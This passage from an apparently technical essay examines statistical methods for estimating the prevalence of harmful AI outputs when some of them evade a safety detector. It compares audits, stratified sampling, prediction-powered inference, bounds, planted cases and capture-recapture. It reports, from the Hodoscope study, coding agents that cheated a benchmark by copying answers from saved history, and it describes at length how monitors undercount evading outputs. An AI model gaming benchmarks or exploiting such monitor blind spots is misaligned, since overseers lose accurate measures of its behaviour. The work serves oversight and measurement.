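|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 95,000 |
| 1% | 870,000 |
| 10% | 7.9 million |

When many users copy the same template, their outputs may fall in a tiny region and soon stand out. If users each find their own way past the detector, their outputs are scattered through ordinary traffic, and detecting them takes far more data. The most serious harms are also harder to detect because there are fewer of them. If the 45 most serious evading outputs from the earlier example fell in a region with 1% of traffic, detecting them alone would take about 38 million outputs.

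These figures are optimistic, because a developer rarely knows a region's usual share exactly. Estimating it from an earlier period of the same length roughly doubles the number of outputs needed in each period. Estimating it from 100,000 labelled harmless outputs gives a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, which is as large as the rise itself, and collecting more new traffic doesn't reduce that error. The developer also usually won't know which region to watch. Testing 10,000 regions of this size, with a threshold that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, raises the number needed from 870,000 to about 3.2 million.

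A company with a popular system could collect that much traffic, but harmless traffic changes too. News events, school terms and new customers could easily raise a topic from 1% of outputs to 1.03%. With enough data, almost every region differs significantly from the previous month, and the developer still has to read outputs to find out why.

### Searching for unfamiliar misbehaviour

If someone has to read outputs anyway, unlabelled data can show them where to start. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It looks for misbehaviour without a list of what counts as misbehaviour. This is useful because a judge can miss a problem that nobody has described to it. On a coding benchmark, some agents had copied the correct answer from the project's saved history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, considered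 such a step routine until the researchers gave it a report describing the problem.

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, such as different models on one benchmark or one model under different conditions. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose, leaving out task-specific details. The tool turns each summary into a vector, places the vectors on a two-dimensional map, and estimates how dense each group's actions are in each part of the map. It then subtracts the other groups' average density from each group's own to find areas where that group does something the others rarely do. People inspect actions from those areas by browsing the map or working through a ranked list, which prioritises the distinctive areas and includes actions from across them.

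The researchers applied the tool to more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tasks. It led them to a previously unknown flaw in the Commit0 benchmark that let agents recover the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The tool also found known forms of cheating in the other two sets. In every set, a reviewer following the ranked list reached a confirmed case within the first four actions on average, compared with 6, 29 and 91 actions when reading at random.

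The approach is appealing for estimating prevalence because it can find harmful outputs that the detector passes. A developer could compare this month's outputs with last month's, or new customers' with old ones'. But evading outputs make up only 0.03% of traffic in the running example, whereas misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions in one of the three sets and 2.0% in another. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster and that the comparison loses power when misbehaviour is equally common in every group. Evasion that was equally common among old and new customers would therefore be hard to find by comparing the two.

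Cases found this way can improve a detector, though not reliably. When the researchers added six examples from Hodoscope to the instructions of several judges, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. A developer who updates a detector with newly found cases therefore has to measure t again, including on the kinds of harm the detector already caught.

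The developer also cannot turn the search results into a rate. The tool selects actions because they are distinctive, so the share of bad actions among those a reviewer reads is weak evidence of their share overall. In the set where misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions, the first confirmed case came, on average, at the fourth action. Treating that as a rate of one in four would overstate the true rate more than twentyfold. Once reviewers recognise a pattern, they can count every instance of it, as the researchers did when they found 79 uses of the saved history among one model's 4,006 actions. But that count covers only the pattern they found, and the number of patterns still hidden is unknown. Zhong and colleagues therefore measure how quickly a reviewer reaches a confirmed case, not what fraction of all cases the tool finds. To estimate that fraction, a developer would need labels for outputs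 drawn with known probabilities, including outputs that look ordinary.

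## What can labels drawn from deployment repair?

In a random audit, experts label outputs drawn from deployment with known probabilities. The calculation doesn't depend on what harmful outputs look like, so it needs no label-shift assumption. Suppose output i has a probability p_i of entering the sample, and the developer counts it, if it is harmful, as 1/p_i harmful outputs. A harmful output with p_i = 0.01 enters one sample in a hundred and counts as 100 when it does, so on average it contributes exactly one. The same is true of every other harmful output, whether or not it evades the detector. The estimate of prevalence is

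(1/N) Σ y_i/p_i,

where N is the number of outputs in deployment, the sum runs over the sample, and y_i is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, this equals the true prevalence, provided that every p_i is above zero and the experts label correctly.

Unlabelled data alone could not show whether there were 700 harmful outputs with no evasion or 1,000, 300 of which evaded the detector. An audit can show this because the experts read the text as well as the detector's score.

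Estimating the total number of harmful outputs requires the sampling probabilities as well as the labels. Suppose experts label 30,000 of a million outputs and find 30 harmful ones. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, labels alone don't determine the outcomes nobody has checked, so these labels are compatible with anything from 30 to 970,030 harmful outputs. If the experts chose the outputs at random, a total far from 1,000 is very unlikely.

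In the simplest design, every output has the same chance of selection, and the estimate is the harmful share of the sample. This requires many labels when harm is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that estimating a prevalence of one in 1,000 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 labels. About 96 of those would be for harmful outputs. Halving the margin to 10% takes 383,762 labels.

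### Sampling by detector score

The developer can save labels by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. In the running example with 300 evading outputs, the detector flags 1,160 outputs and passes 998,840. Experts can label every flagged output, and they find 660 harmful ones with no sampling error. The other 340 harmful outputs are among the unflagged ones, about one in every 2,940, so finding ten of them takes about 29,400 labels on average. Each of those ten stands for about 34 harmful outputs, which adds 340 to the 660 and gives the correct total of 1,000.

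The detector decides which outputs the experts read most, but it doesn't decide which ones count as harmful. Wei and colleagues therefore note that a poor classifier can make a stratified estimate less efficient but can't bias it. The table shows what happens when the detector gets worse and the experts still read every flagged output and 29,400 unflagged ones:

| Harmful outputs the detector misses | Adjusted count with t = 0.90 | Average audit estimate | Standard error of the audit |
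|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 57 |
| 340 | 733 | 1,000 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 182 |

In the last row, the detector misses everything, and the audit is about as precise as a simple random sample of the same size.

Auditing the most serious harms takes much more work. In the earlier example, the detector misses 41 of the 50 most serious outputs. Finding ten of those 41 requires labeling about 244,000 unflagged outputs. If an expert needs two minutes for each, that is about 8,100 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work. With only ten cases, the estimate of the number missed would still have a standard error of nearly a third of its value.

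The developer can also get the deployment detection rate t′ from these labels, but only by applying the weights. Experts in the example find 670 harmful outputs, of which the detector flagged 660. Without weights, the detection rate appears to be 660/670, or 98.5%. Counting each of the 10 unflagged outputs as 34 gives the correct rate of 660/1,000, or 66%. Wu and Resnick warn against omitting the weights, because choosing a sample by score changes how scores are distributed within each class.

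### When one case decides the estimate

Weights can make an unbiased estimate very unstable. Suppose the developer also uses scores to divide the unflagged outputs. Experts read half of the 10,000 with middling scores and one in 250 of the 988,840 with low scores, which takes about 10,100 labels in all, including the flagged outputs. Of the 340 missed harmful outputs, 40 have middling scores and 300 have low ones. Each low-scoring case in the sample adds 250 to the estimate:

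| Low-scoring harmful outputs in the sample | Chance | Approximate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 700 |
| 1 | 36% | 950 |
| 2 | 22% | 1,200 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 1,450 or more |

These estimates average 1,000, but in three audits out of ten the experts find no harmful outputs with low scores. The developer then gets about 700, close to the adjusted count of 733, and may think the audit confirms that incorrect count. The usual formula for the standard error makes this mistake more likely, because it gives zero variance for any stratum with no harmful outputs in the sample.

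This design would have worked well before evasion. If the detector missed only 100 harmful outputs and 90 of those had middling scores, the standard error would be about 51, half that of the simpler split into flagged and unflagged outputs with the same number of labels. With evasion, the standard error is 273, compared with 194 for the simpler split. When developers tune a sampling plan to familiar harm, they sample least where evading outputs are most common.

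Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, found a similar loss without an adversary. They estimated how often deployed classifiers made mistakes and compared sampling methods by mean squared error. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, sampling in proportion to a badly aligned score was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Dividing the data into strata first and sampling by score within each raised this to 1.65. On images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. They state that the gain can disappear when the score is a very poor guide to where the errors are.

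A developer can limit the effect of evasion by drawing part of the sample uniformly at random. If half the draws are made without using the detector's score, every output keeps at least half the chance of selection it would have in a simple random sample of the same size, so its weight can be at most twice as large. However, half of the labels then no longer benefit from the detector when it works well.

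### Using the detector to correct the estimate

So far, the detector has only helped to choose which outputs experts read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) separates this use of automatic scores from a second one, which is to adjust the estimate after the labels arrive. Prediction-powered inference is a method of the second kind. It starts from the detector's count and subtracts the average error found in a random sample:

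estimate = flagged share − average of (flag − label) in the audit.

In the running example, the detector flags 1,160 outputs per million. A random audit of 100,000 outputs would contain, on average, 116 flagged outputs and 100 harmful ones. The excess of 16 flags is equivalent to 160 per million, and subtracting it from 1,160 gives an estimate of 1,000 harmful outputs per million. The developer doesn't need separate values for t and f, or the old labelled set.

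Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with the adjusted count when both use labels drawn at random from the data in question. They prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples whenever the detector is imperfect but better than chance. They also study a tuned version, which multiplies the detector's contribution by a number chosen to minimise the variance. For the running example, 100,000 labels per million outputs give these standard errors:

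| How the developer uses the labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | 95 |
| Random sample, adjusted count with newly measured t′ and f | 122 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 87 |
| Random sample, tuned prediction-powered inference | 75 |
| All flagged outputs, plus a random sample of unflagged ones | 56 |

Putting the new error rates into the old formula removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is less precise than one that ignores the detector. Plain prediction-powered inference can also be less precise than using the labels alone. If the hospital in the earlier example doubles the false-positive rate, the standard error of plain prediction-powered inference rises to 110, while that of the labels alone stays at 95. The tuned version avoids this by giving the detector less influence. The best design here uses the detector to choose the sample.

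Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, using two LLM judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and a tenth of these served as labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 for the adjusted count. The judges' t − f ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 across the comparisons, so it would have been unsafe to use error rates from one comparison in another. Chen and colleagues split the votes at random, as Lee and colleagues did in their test, and leave labels from a different population to future work.

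Labels can also improve the predictions while an audit is under way. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each output to label based on the previous labels, and may retrain the predictor after every one. Their estimate remains unbiased as long as the predictor and the sampling probabilities depend only on labels already collected, and every unlabelled output keeps some chance of selection. A developer who found one evading output could therefore sample similar ones more heavily for the rest of the audit. On eight datasets, the method was usually more efficient than an earlier one that considers outputs in a fixed order, but it was sometimes less efficient than simpler methods, including uniform sampling.

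### Audits on social media

Social media companies already measure prevalence this way. Facebook labels a sample of the content people see to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. The estimate includes content that nobody detected or reported, which counts of removed posts leave out. Facebook samples views instead of posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once. This differs from measuring the prevalence of harmful outputs, since one widely seen post can outweigh thousands that nobody reads.

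Pinterest also weights prevalence by views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. It gives each item a sampling weight of

C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from the company's safety models, and ν and γ control how much each matters. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero for items that score close to zero. New items without a score receive a typical one, so they stay in the population. Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample in three policy areas.

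A language model then labels the sample, at about 5% of the cost of human review. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to each area's average. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that a few items with large weights can sway a day's estimate, so they keep the sampled items for people to check. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it computes the estimate with both the old and new versions and expects the two results to agree within sampling error. If people were evading the detector, a count adjusted with old error rates would fail this check. Pinterest doesn't publish its prevalence figures, so outsiders can't use them to assess the system's accuracy.

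Wei and colleagues propose audits as a way for platforms to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. If platforms take the word literally, their reports can be misleading. Because most comments in the study were harmless, a simple keyword filter was almost 95% accurate even though it caught only 33% of toxic comments. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall (the detection rate). Recall requires an estimate of what the filter missed, so experts have to label content that it passed.

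They tested stratified sampling on comments that this filter had passed, 4.1% of which were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% took 2,247 labels with random sampling. It took about 940 when they divided the comments into eight equal groups by classifier score and used 50 pilot labels per group to decide how to allocate the rest.

In a second test, they estimated how much moderators missed on six Reddit forums in December 2022, using personal attacks as the violation. Experts labelled 400 visible comments per forum. In r/politics, 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most 10% of all personal attacks. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of the visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed at most 84% of the total. These rates are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. Stratification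 would still reduce the labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though the classifier that defined the groups came from a different forum.

The published intervals look too narrow. In r/legaladvice, 1.5% of 400 comments broke the rules, which is only six comments, and an ordinary binomial interval for that rate runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. The detection rate could then be anywhere from about 70% to 93%, whereas Wei and colleagues give 81% to 86%. An audit of AI outputs would need a far larger sample to estimate a harm rate of 0.1% precisely, because harmful outputs would be even rarer than these rule-breaking comments.

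### When the labeller is deceived too

An audit estimates the share of outputs that its labellers would call harmful. If evasion also deceives the labellers, the estimate is too low, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. Suppose experts recognise all 700 familiar harmful outputs but only half of the 300 evading ones. The audit then estimates 850 harmful outputs on average, when there are actually 1,000.

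Language models that label outputs may miss the same harmful outputs as the detector. If a labelling model recognises 90% of familiar harmful outputs and 10% of evading ones, exactly as the detector does, the audit gives 660 even without false positives. A developer who corrects this with the labelling model's old detection rate of 0.90 gets 733, the same answer as without an audit, because the correction makes the label-shift assumption about the labeller.

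Pinterest's labelling model is independent of the models that enforce its rules, which reduces this risk. On expert-labelled test sets, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. However, average accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of accuracy on evading content, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes. Dobi and colleagues describe an optional correction for labelling errors that uses error rates from a current validation set. Pinterest leaves this correction out of its main figure and instead monitors the error rates, partly by sending a random subsample of each day's items to people. For a developer in the running example, 1,000 randomly chosen outputs would contain an evading one less than a third of the time, so a subsample of that size would rarely reveal that the labelling model misses evading outputs.

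Labellers can also make the estimate too high. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful adds about 999 per million to the estimate, roughly doubling it. When two people labelled the same 100 Reddit comments for Wei and colleagues, they agreed on 96. That level of disagreement is tolerable when 7% of comments are violations, but at a prevalence of 0.1% the disagreements would far outnumber the harmful outputs. A second expert can quickly check every output that the first marked as harmful, because there are few of them. This removes false positives but doesn't find the harmful outputs that the first expert missed. If the first expert missed 150 evading outputs per million, a second would have to reread about 6,700 outputs to find each one, and would need some way of recognising what the first did not.

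### Harm and traffic outside the sample

More context may help experts recognize harm. To find a deception like that of the dating-app network described earlier, they would have to sample whole accounts, or at least whole conversations, with known probabilities. The same weighting, applied to accounts instead of outputs, then estimates the share of accounts involved in harm.

Accounts take much longer to read. Suppose the million outputs come from 10,000 accounts with 100 outputs each, and 20 of them are running frauds that experts can detect only by reading an account's full history. To find ten of the 20 in a random sample, experts would have to read 5,000 accounts, or 500,000 outputs. Dobi and colleagues mention sampling users first and then items within each user's history, to estimate how many people see violating content, but they leave a full treatment to future work. Experts might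 need to read the whole history to detect fraud spread across it, because a few items from each account could look harmless.

Privacy rules can make some traffic impossible to sample. Wei and colleagues had to justify their use of Reddit comments under EU data protection law even though the comments were already public, and private conversations are more sensitive. If a contract or privacy setting prevents a developer from reading some outputs, those outputs have zero probability of being sampled, and no weight can represent them.

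Suppose the developer can't read 20% of the million outputs, and that half of the 1,000 harmful ones are in that 20%. A perfect audit of the rest finds a prevalence of 500 in 800,000, or 625 per million. This is correct for the outputs the experts could read, but it applies to all traffic only if harm is equally common in the unread part. Users could make that assumption false by moving their harmful requests to the part that nobody reads.

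### Labels that age

An audit describes the period the developer sampled. Wu and Resnick point out that a researcher can safely use scores to choose which items to label within one dataset, but when applying the results to later data, the researcher must again choose between assuming label shift and assuming a fixed calibration curve.

Labels can become misleading within a quarter. Suppose an audit finds 1,000 harmful outputs and correctly measures t′ as 0.66, and that the next quarter's traffic matches the second quarter in the earlier example of a reversed trend, with 1,300 harmful outputs. A developer who uses the audited rate to calculate the adjusted count for that next quarter gets about 1,045. This is closer to the true count than the 766 obtained with the original rate of 0.90, but it shows a rise of less than 5% when harmful outputs rose by 30%.

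A developer that audits every quarter doesn't have to assume that t′ is constant, but it has to label another 29,400 unflagged outputs each time. Pinterest sometimes pools several days' labels when violations are rare. Pooling gives more harmful cases to count, but it estimates the average over the whole period. In the example, combining two quarterly audits would give about 1,150, which is too high for the first quarter and too low for the second. When users adapt faster, a developer can usefully pool labels only over a shorter period, so each estimate is based on fewer harmful outputs.

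## What can be concluded when deployment labels are too few?

An audit like the one in the running example takes almost 30,000 labels a quarter, and many developers will have far fewer. They can still work out which prevalence values are compatible with their flags, an approach econometricians call partial identification. A researcher who can't justify a single value for an unknown quantity chooses a range that is easier to defend, then calculates the range of answers it implies.

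Manski and Molinari (2020) used the approach in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, early in the pandemic, when health services had tested fewer than 2% of people in Illinois, New York and Italy, and the tests missed some infections. They consider it misguided to publish a single figure that depends on poorly justified assumptions.

### A range for the detection rate

The adjusted count would be correct with t′ in place of t. It would then be (q − f)/(t′ − f), which gets smaller as t′ gets larger. If t′ lies between a floor L and a ceiling U, then

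(q − f)/(U − f) ≤ π ≤ (q − f)/(L − f).

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, derives bounds of this kind for a test without false positives and notes that the adjusted-count formula extends them to tests with false positives. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data and the assumption.

In the running example with 300 evading outputs, q − f is 0.0006595. The developer can set the ceiling at the old rate of 0.90, because evasion only lowers the detection rate. That gives a lower bound of 733 harmful outputs per million. The upper bound depends on the floor:

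| Floor for t′ | Upper bound, per million | Evading share at the floor, if the detector flags no evading outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 943 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1,320 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 2,200 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 6,630 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 69,400 | 99% |

Without a floor on the detection rate, the flags are compatible with any prevalence from 733 per million to 100%. If every output were harmful, a detection rate of 0.00116 would produce the same number of flags. The developer therefore has to justify the floor, but the tests described earlier do not rule out a t′ of 0.4 or less.

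The ceiling of 0.90 on t′ matters less, because raising it to 1 reduces the lower bound only from 733 to 660. The true value of t′ could be above 0.90 if testers built the labelled set from unusually difficult cases. Manski and Molinari also found that a lower bound was easy to get but a credible upper bound was hard. Their interval for the share of people infected by 6 April 2020 ran from 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois and from 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy.

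As with the adjusted count, more traffic reduces only the sampling error, so it doesn't narrow the range of 733 to 1,320. Uncertainty about false positives widens the range, unless experts read the flags and remove the false ones. If f could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.0006, the range becomes 622 to 1,520.

Stoye's bounds allow the detection rate to change, as long as it stays within the range. This is useful when users are adapting, but it makes trends hard to establish. In the earlier example of a reversed trend, harm rose from 1,000 to 1,300 while the adjusted count fell to 766. With t′ between 0.5 and 0.9, the bounds on harm are 1,000 to 1,800 in the first quarter and 766 to 1,380 in the second. The developer can't tell whether harm rose or fell, but this is better than wrongly reporting a fall. Manski and Molinari could tighten their bounds over time because the number of people who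 have ever been infected never falls. The developer can't do the same because the prevalence of harmful outputs can fall.

A floor on recall that is reasonable for harmful outputs overall may be too high for the most serious ones. In the earlier example, the detector flags nine of the 50 most serious outputs. Assuming recall between 0.5 and 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 to 18 such outputs, far below the true 50. Lowering the floor to 0.1 widens the estimate to 10 to 90, which includes the true number.

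### Other quantities to bound

Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong. Stoye objects that this would count at least 10% of tested people as infected even if every test came back negative, and that no data could bring the upper bound below 40%. The assumption can also imply an implausibly low detection rate. If 10% of tests are positive, it implies that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections. Stoye instead assumed a detection rate between 70% and 95%, and got an upper bound of 27.9% for Illinois on 6 April.

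A developer might correspondingly assume that, say, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 unflagged outputs is harmful. This adds between 100 and 1,000 harmful outputs per million to the estimate in every period, even one with no harm at all. A floor for t′ has the opposite weakness. If all the users behind some grave harm evade the detector completely, the detector produces no correct flags, and dividing their number by any floor gives an estimate of zero.

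The share of harmful outputs among unflagged ones is also practical to use, because even a small random audit can put an upper limit on it. Suppose experts label 3,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, which would happen about 36% of the time in the running example. The 95% upper limit for harm among unflagged outputs is then about 1,000 per million. Adding the 660 harmful outputs that experts confirmed among the flags gives an overall upper limit of about 1,660 per million. Calculating this limit requires no floor for t′, but it requires labellers who can recognise evading outputs.

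Some traffic may never reach the detector or the experts. Stoye deals with untested people by bounding κ, the odds that an infected person gets tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person does. For COVID-19, Stoye assumes κ is at least 1, since people with symptoms were more likely to be tested. For AI systems, κ could plausibly be below 1, because people who intend harm may prefer systems whose traffic nobody can read.

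In the previous section's example, the developer couldn't read 20% of outputs, which included half of the 1,000 harmful ones. The odds that a harmless output is readable are four to one. If κ is at least a quarter, the odds that a harmful output is readable are at least even. The readable part contains 500 harmful outputs, so the total is at most about 1,000. If κ could be as low as a tenth, the maximum is about 1,750.

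### Planted cases

A developer can also try to measure t′ by having experts plant outputs they know to be harmful in live traffic and record how many the detector flags. With 1,000 planted outputs, the standard error of the detection rate is only about 1.5 percentage points, and nobody has to search a million outputs to find harmful ones.

Replanting the old labelled outputs would tell the developer little about the detector, which would flag 90% of them again. It could still test human reviewers who work through the flags. To measure t′, the planted cases have to resemble harmful outputs as they now occur, including the share that evade the detector:

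| Planted cases | Share flagged | Resulting estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| All familiar | 0.90 | 733 |
| 30% evading, as in deployment | 0.66 | 1,000 |
| Half evading | 0.50 | 1,320 |
| All evading | 0.10 | 6,630 |

To choose the right row, the experts would need to know the evading share e, which the developer does not know. They can use planted cases to measure r, the share of evading outputs that the detector flags, but only for forms of evasion that they have thought of and can reproduce.

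Airports have long used planted cases to assess baggage screeners. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

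Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, which was lower than their rate for planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on planted images shouldn't be expected to find 90% of actual threats. A developer who divided its detections by 0.90 when the true detection rate was 0.79 would underestimate prevalence by about 12%.

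The hit rate on planted images also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have become familiar with the images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Similarly, if a developer trained a detector on last year's planted cases and then tested it on the same cases, the measured rate would rise even if the detector caught no more real evasion.

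The covert tests were also staged, so they don't measure how many real smugglers get through. After allowing for other differences, the odds of detection in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. The 79% figure therefore depends on the mix of simple and complex tests that the airport's testers chose.

Who runs the tests also matters. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told a US Senate committee that the Transportation Security Administration had hired a contractor to check the covert tests its local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and the agency's own data had probably overstated their performance. The agency was still investigating why. Good Morning America reported that in another round of tests, undercover government teams got weapons or explosives past US screeners 95% of the time, which is a detection rate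 of 5%. The European rate, also from staged smuggling, was about 16 times as high, though the two results aren't comparable.

Grover also describes "red team" tests based on current threat intelligence. These vary between airports, so their results are difficult to compare. Developers face a similar choice between planted cases that follow the latest known evasion, which give a more relevant t′, and a fixed set, which makes it easier to compare results across months. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of images that represent the items screeners need to find. However, no expert can know whether a library represents evasion that nobody has seen.

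### Two detectors as two samples

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample carries marks, the first sample was probably about a tenth of the population. This is capture-recapture, and a developer can apply it by running two detectors on the same outputs and having experts remove the false flags. If the detectors find n₁ and n₂ harmful outputs, and m of these appear on both lists, the estimated total is

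n₁ × n₂/m.

The formula doesn't use an old detection rate, so it seems to avoid label shift. But it assumes that the two detectors are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to flag a harmful output that the first missed as one that it caught. Suppose each detector flags 90% of the 700 familiar outputs and 10% of the 300 evading ones, independently within each group:

| Harmful outputs | Second detector flags | Second detector misses |
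|---|---|---|
| First detector flags | 570 | 90 |
| First detector misses | 90 | 250 |

Each detector catches 660 harmful outputs, with 570 caught by both, so the estimated total is 660 × 660/570, or 764, when the true number is 1,000. The second detector catches 86% of the outputs the first caught, but only 26% of those it missed. Although neither detector influences the other, they miss mostly the same outputs because evading outputs are hard for both to detect. If neither detector could flag any evading outputs, the estimate would be 700.

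*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) reports that the same downward bias is common in human rights work, where researchers compare lists of victims. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions cancer registries, where severe cases are more likely to appear in both hospital records and death certificates. In the same way, blatantly harmful outputs are more likely to appear on both detectors' lists.

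*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a weaker assumption, that the detectors are independent among outputs with the same measured characteristics. If experts could sort the flagged outputs into familiar and evading ones, they could apply the formula to each group. This would give 630 × 630/567 = 700 familiar outputs and 30 × 30/3 = 300 evading ones. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on the three evading outputs that both detectors flagged, and would be 450 if there had been only two. The method also fails if the evading group mixes outputs that are easy and hard to detect.

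Adding a third detector helps only partly. A common model for three lists allows any two to be dependent, but assumes that their dependence is the same whether or not an item is on the third. If the third detector has the same detection rates as the others, this model gives an estimate of about 850. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the corresponding assumption is harder to interpret with more than three lists.

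Sun and colleagues replace independence with a range. For two lists, they measure dependence by the odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if they tend to contain the same items. The total is then

items on at least one list + odds ratio × (only on the first × only on the second)/(on both).

In the running example, this is 750 + 14.2 × the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 gives 764, one of 5 gives 821, and one of 50 gives 1,461. The true odds ratio is 17.6, but calculating it requires counting the 250 outputs that neither detector flagged. A developer who assumed that the ratio was at most 5, which might seem cautious, would get a narrow range, 764 to 821, that excludes the true value of 1,000.

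The second detector is still useful because experts have now confirmed 750 different harmful outputs, which raises the lower bound from 733. This bound requires no assumption about either detector's detection rate. If the second list came from different evidence, such as reports from victims, the text of the outputs alone might cause less overlap between the two lists. Victims' reports would still miss harms that have no visible victim.

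### Quantifiers built to tolerate contamination

Some quantifiers are designed to work even when a few outputs belong to none of the labelled classes. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* proves a guarantee for a family of them. The family includes maximum likelihood, so the guarantee covers the expectation-maximisation approach of Saerens and colleagues. It allows a fraction λ₀ of deployment outputs to come from any other distribution. In the running example, these are the 300 evading outputs per million, so λ₀ = 0.0003.

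The method estimates the mix of classes before contamination by dividing each known class's share by 1 − λ₀. For familiar harmful outputs, this gives 0.0007/0.9997, or about 700 per million. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would therefore leave out all 300 evading outputs. That is sensible when contamination is noise, such as corrupted records, but here the contamination is part of the harm that the developer wants to measure.

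The guarantee is also too loose for rare harm. An error as large as the contaminated share would already be 300 per million, on a target of 700. The actual bound is weaker, because it limits the square of the error. For n outputs and k classes, it has the form

C × (total error)² ≤ λ₀ + [k log(n/k) + ξ]/n,

where C depends on how distinct the classes are, and a larger ξ gives more confidence in the bound. If C were 1, the contamination alone would allow a total error of √0.0003, or about 0.017. Half of that falls on the harmful class, which is about 8,700 outputs per million. This is a worst case, and the method may do far better in practice, but the guarantee doesn't promise that it will.

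By the paper's criterion, contamination does little damage only when λ₀ is small compared with k log(n/k)/n. For two classes and a million outputs, that threshold is about 0.000026, and λ₀ is more than ten times as large. The threshold falls as traffic grows, so the same evasion matters more. The guarantee covers any contamination with a fixed distribution. The paper leaves adversarial contamination, the case closest to users who adapt, to future work.

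### What each method assumes about unseen evasion

Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption about outputs that nobody has identified:

| Method | Assumption about unseen evasion | Result per million |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted count | It doesn't lower the detection rate | 733 |
| Range for t′ of 0.5 to 0.9 | It doesn't lower the detection rate below 0.5 | 733 to 1,320 |
| Range for t′ of 0.1 to 0.9 | It doesn't lower the detection rate below 0.1 | 733 to 6,630 |
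| Planted cases, all familiar | The detector flags it as often as the planted cases | 733 |
| Two detectors, assumed independent | One detector's misses are no harder for the other | 764 |
| Two detectors, odds ratio of 1 to 20 | The detectors' misses overlap only up to a stated limit | 764 to 1,034 |
| Robust quantification | It isn't part of what is being counted | About 700 at best |
| 3,000 unflagged outputs labelled, none harmful | Experts recognise it when they read it | 660 to 1,660 |

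The wider ranges contain the true figure of 1,000 and the single estimates don't, but a wider range isn't better in itself. The range for two detectors is narrow, and it is correct only because the assumed limit of 20 happens to exceed the true odds ratio. A developer would struggle to justify that limit, since few people have an intuition for odds ratios between detectors. A floor for t′ is easier to discuss because anyone can ask whether more than 44% of harmful outputs might be invisible to the detector, and look for evidence.

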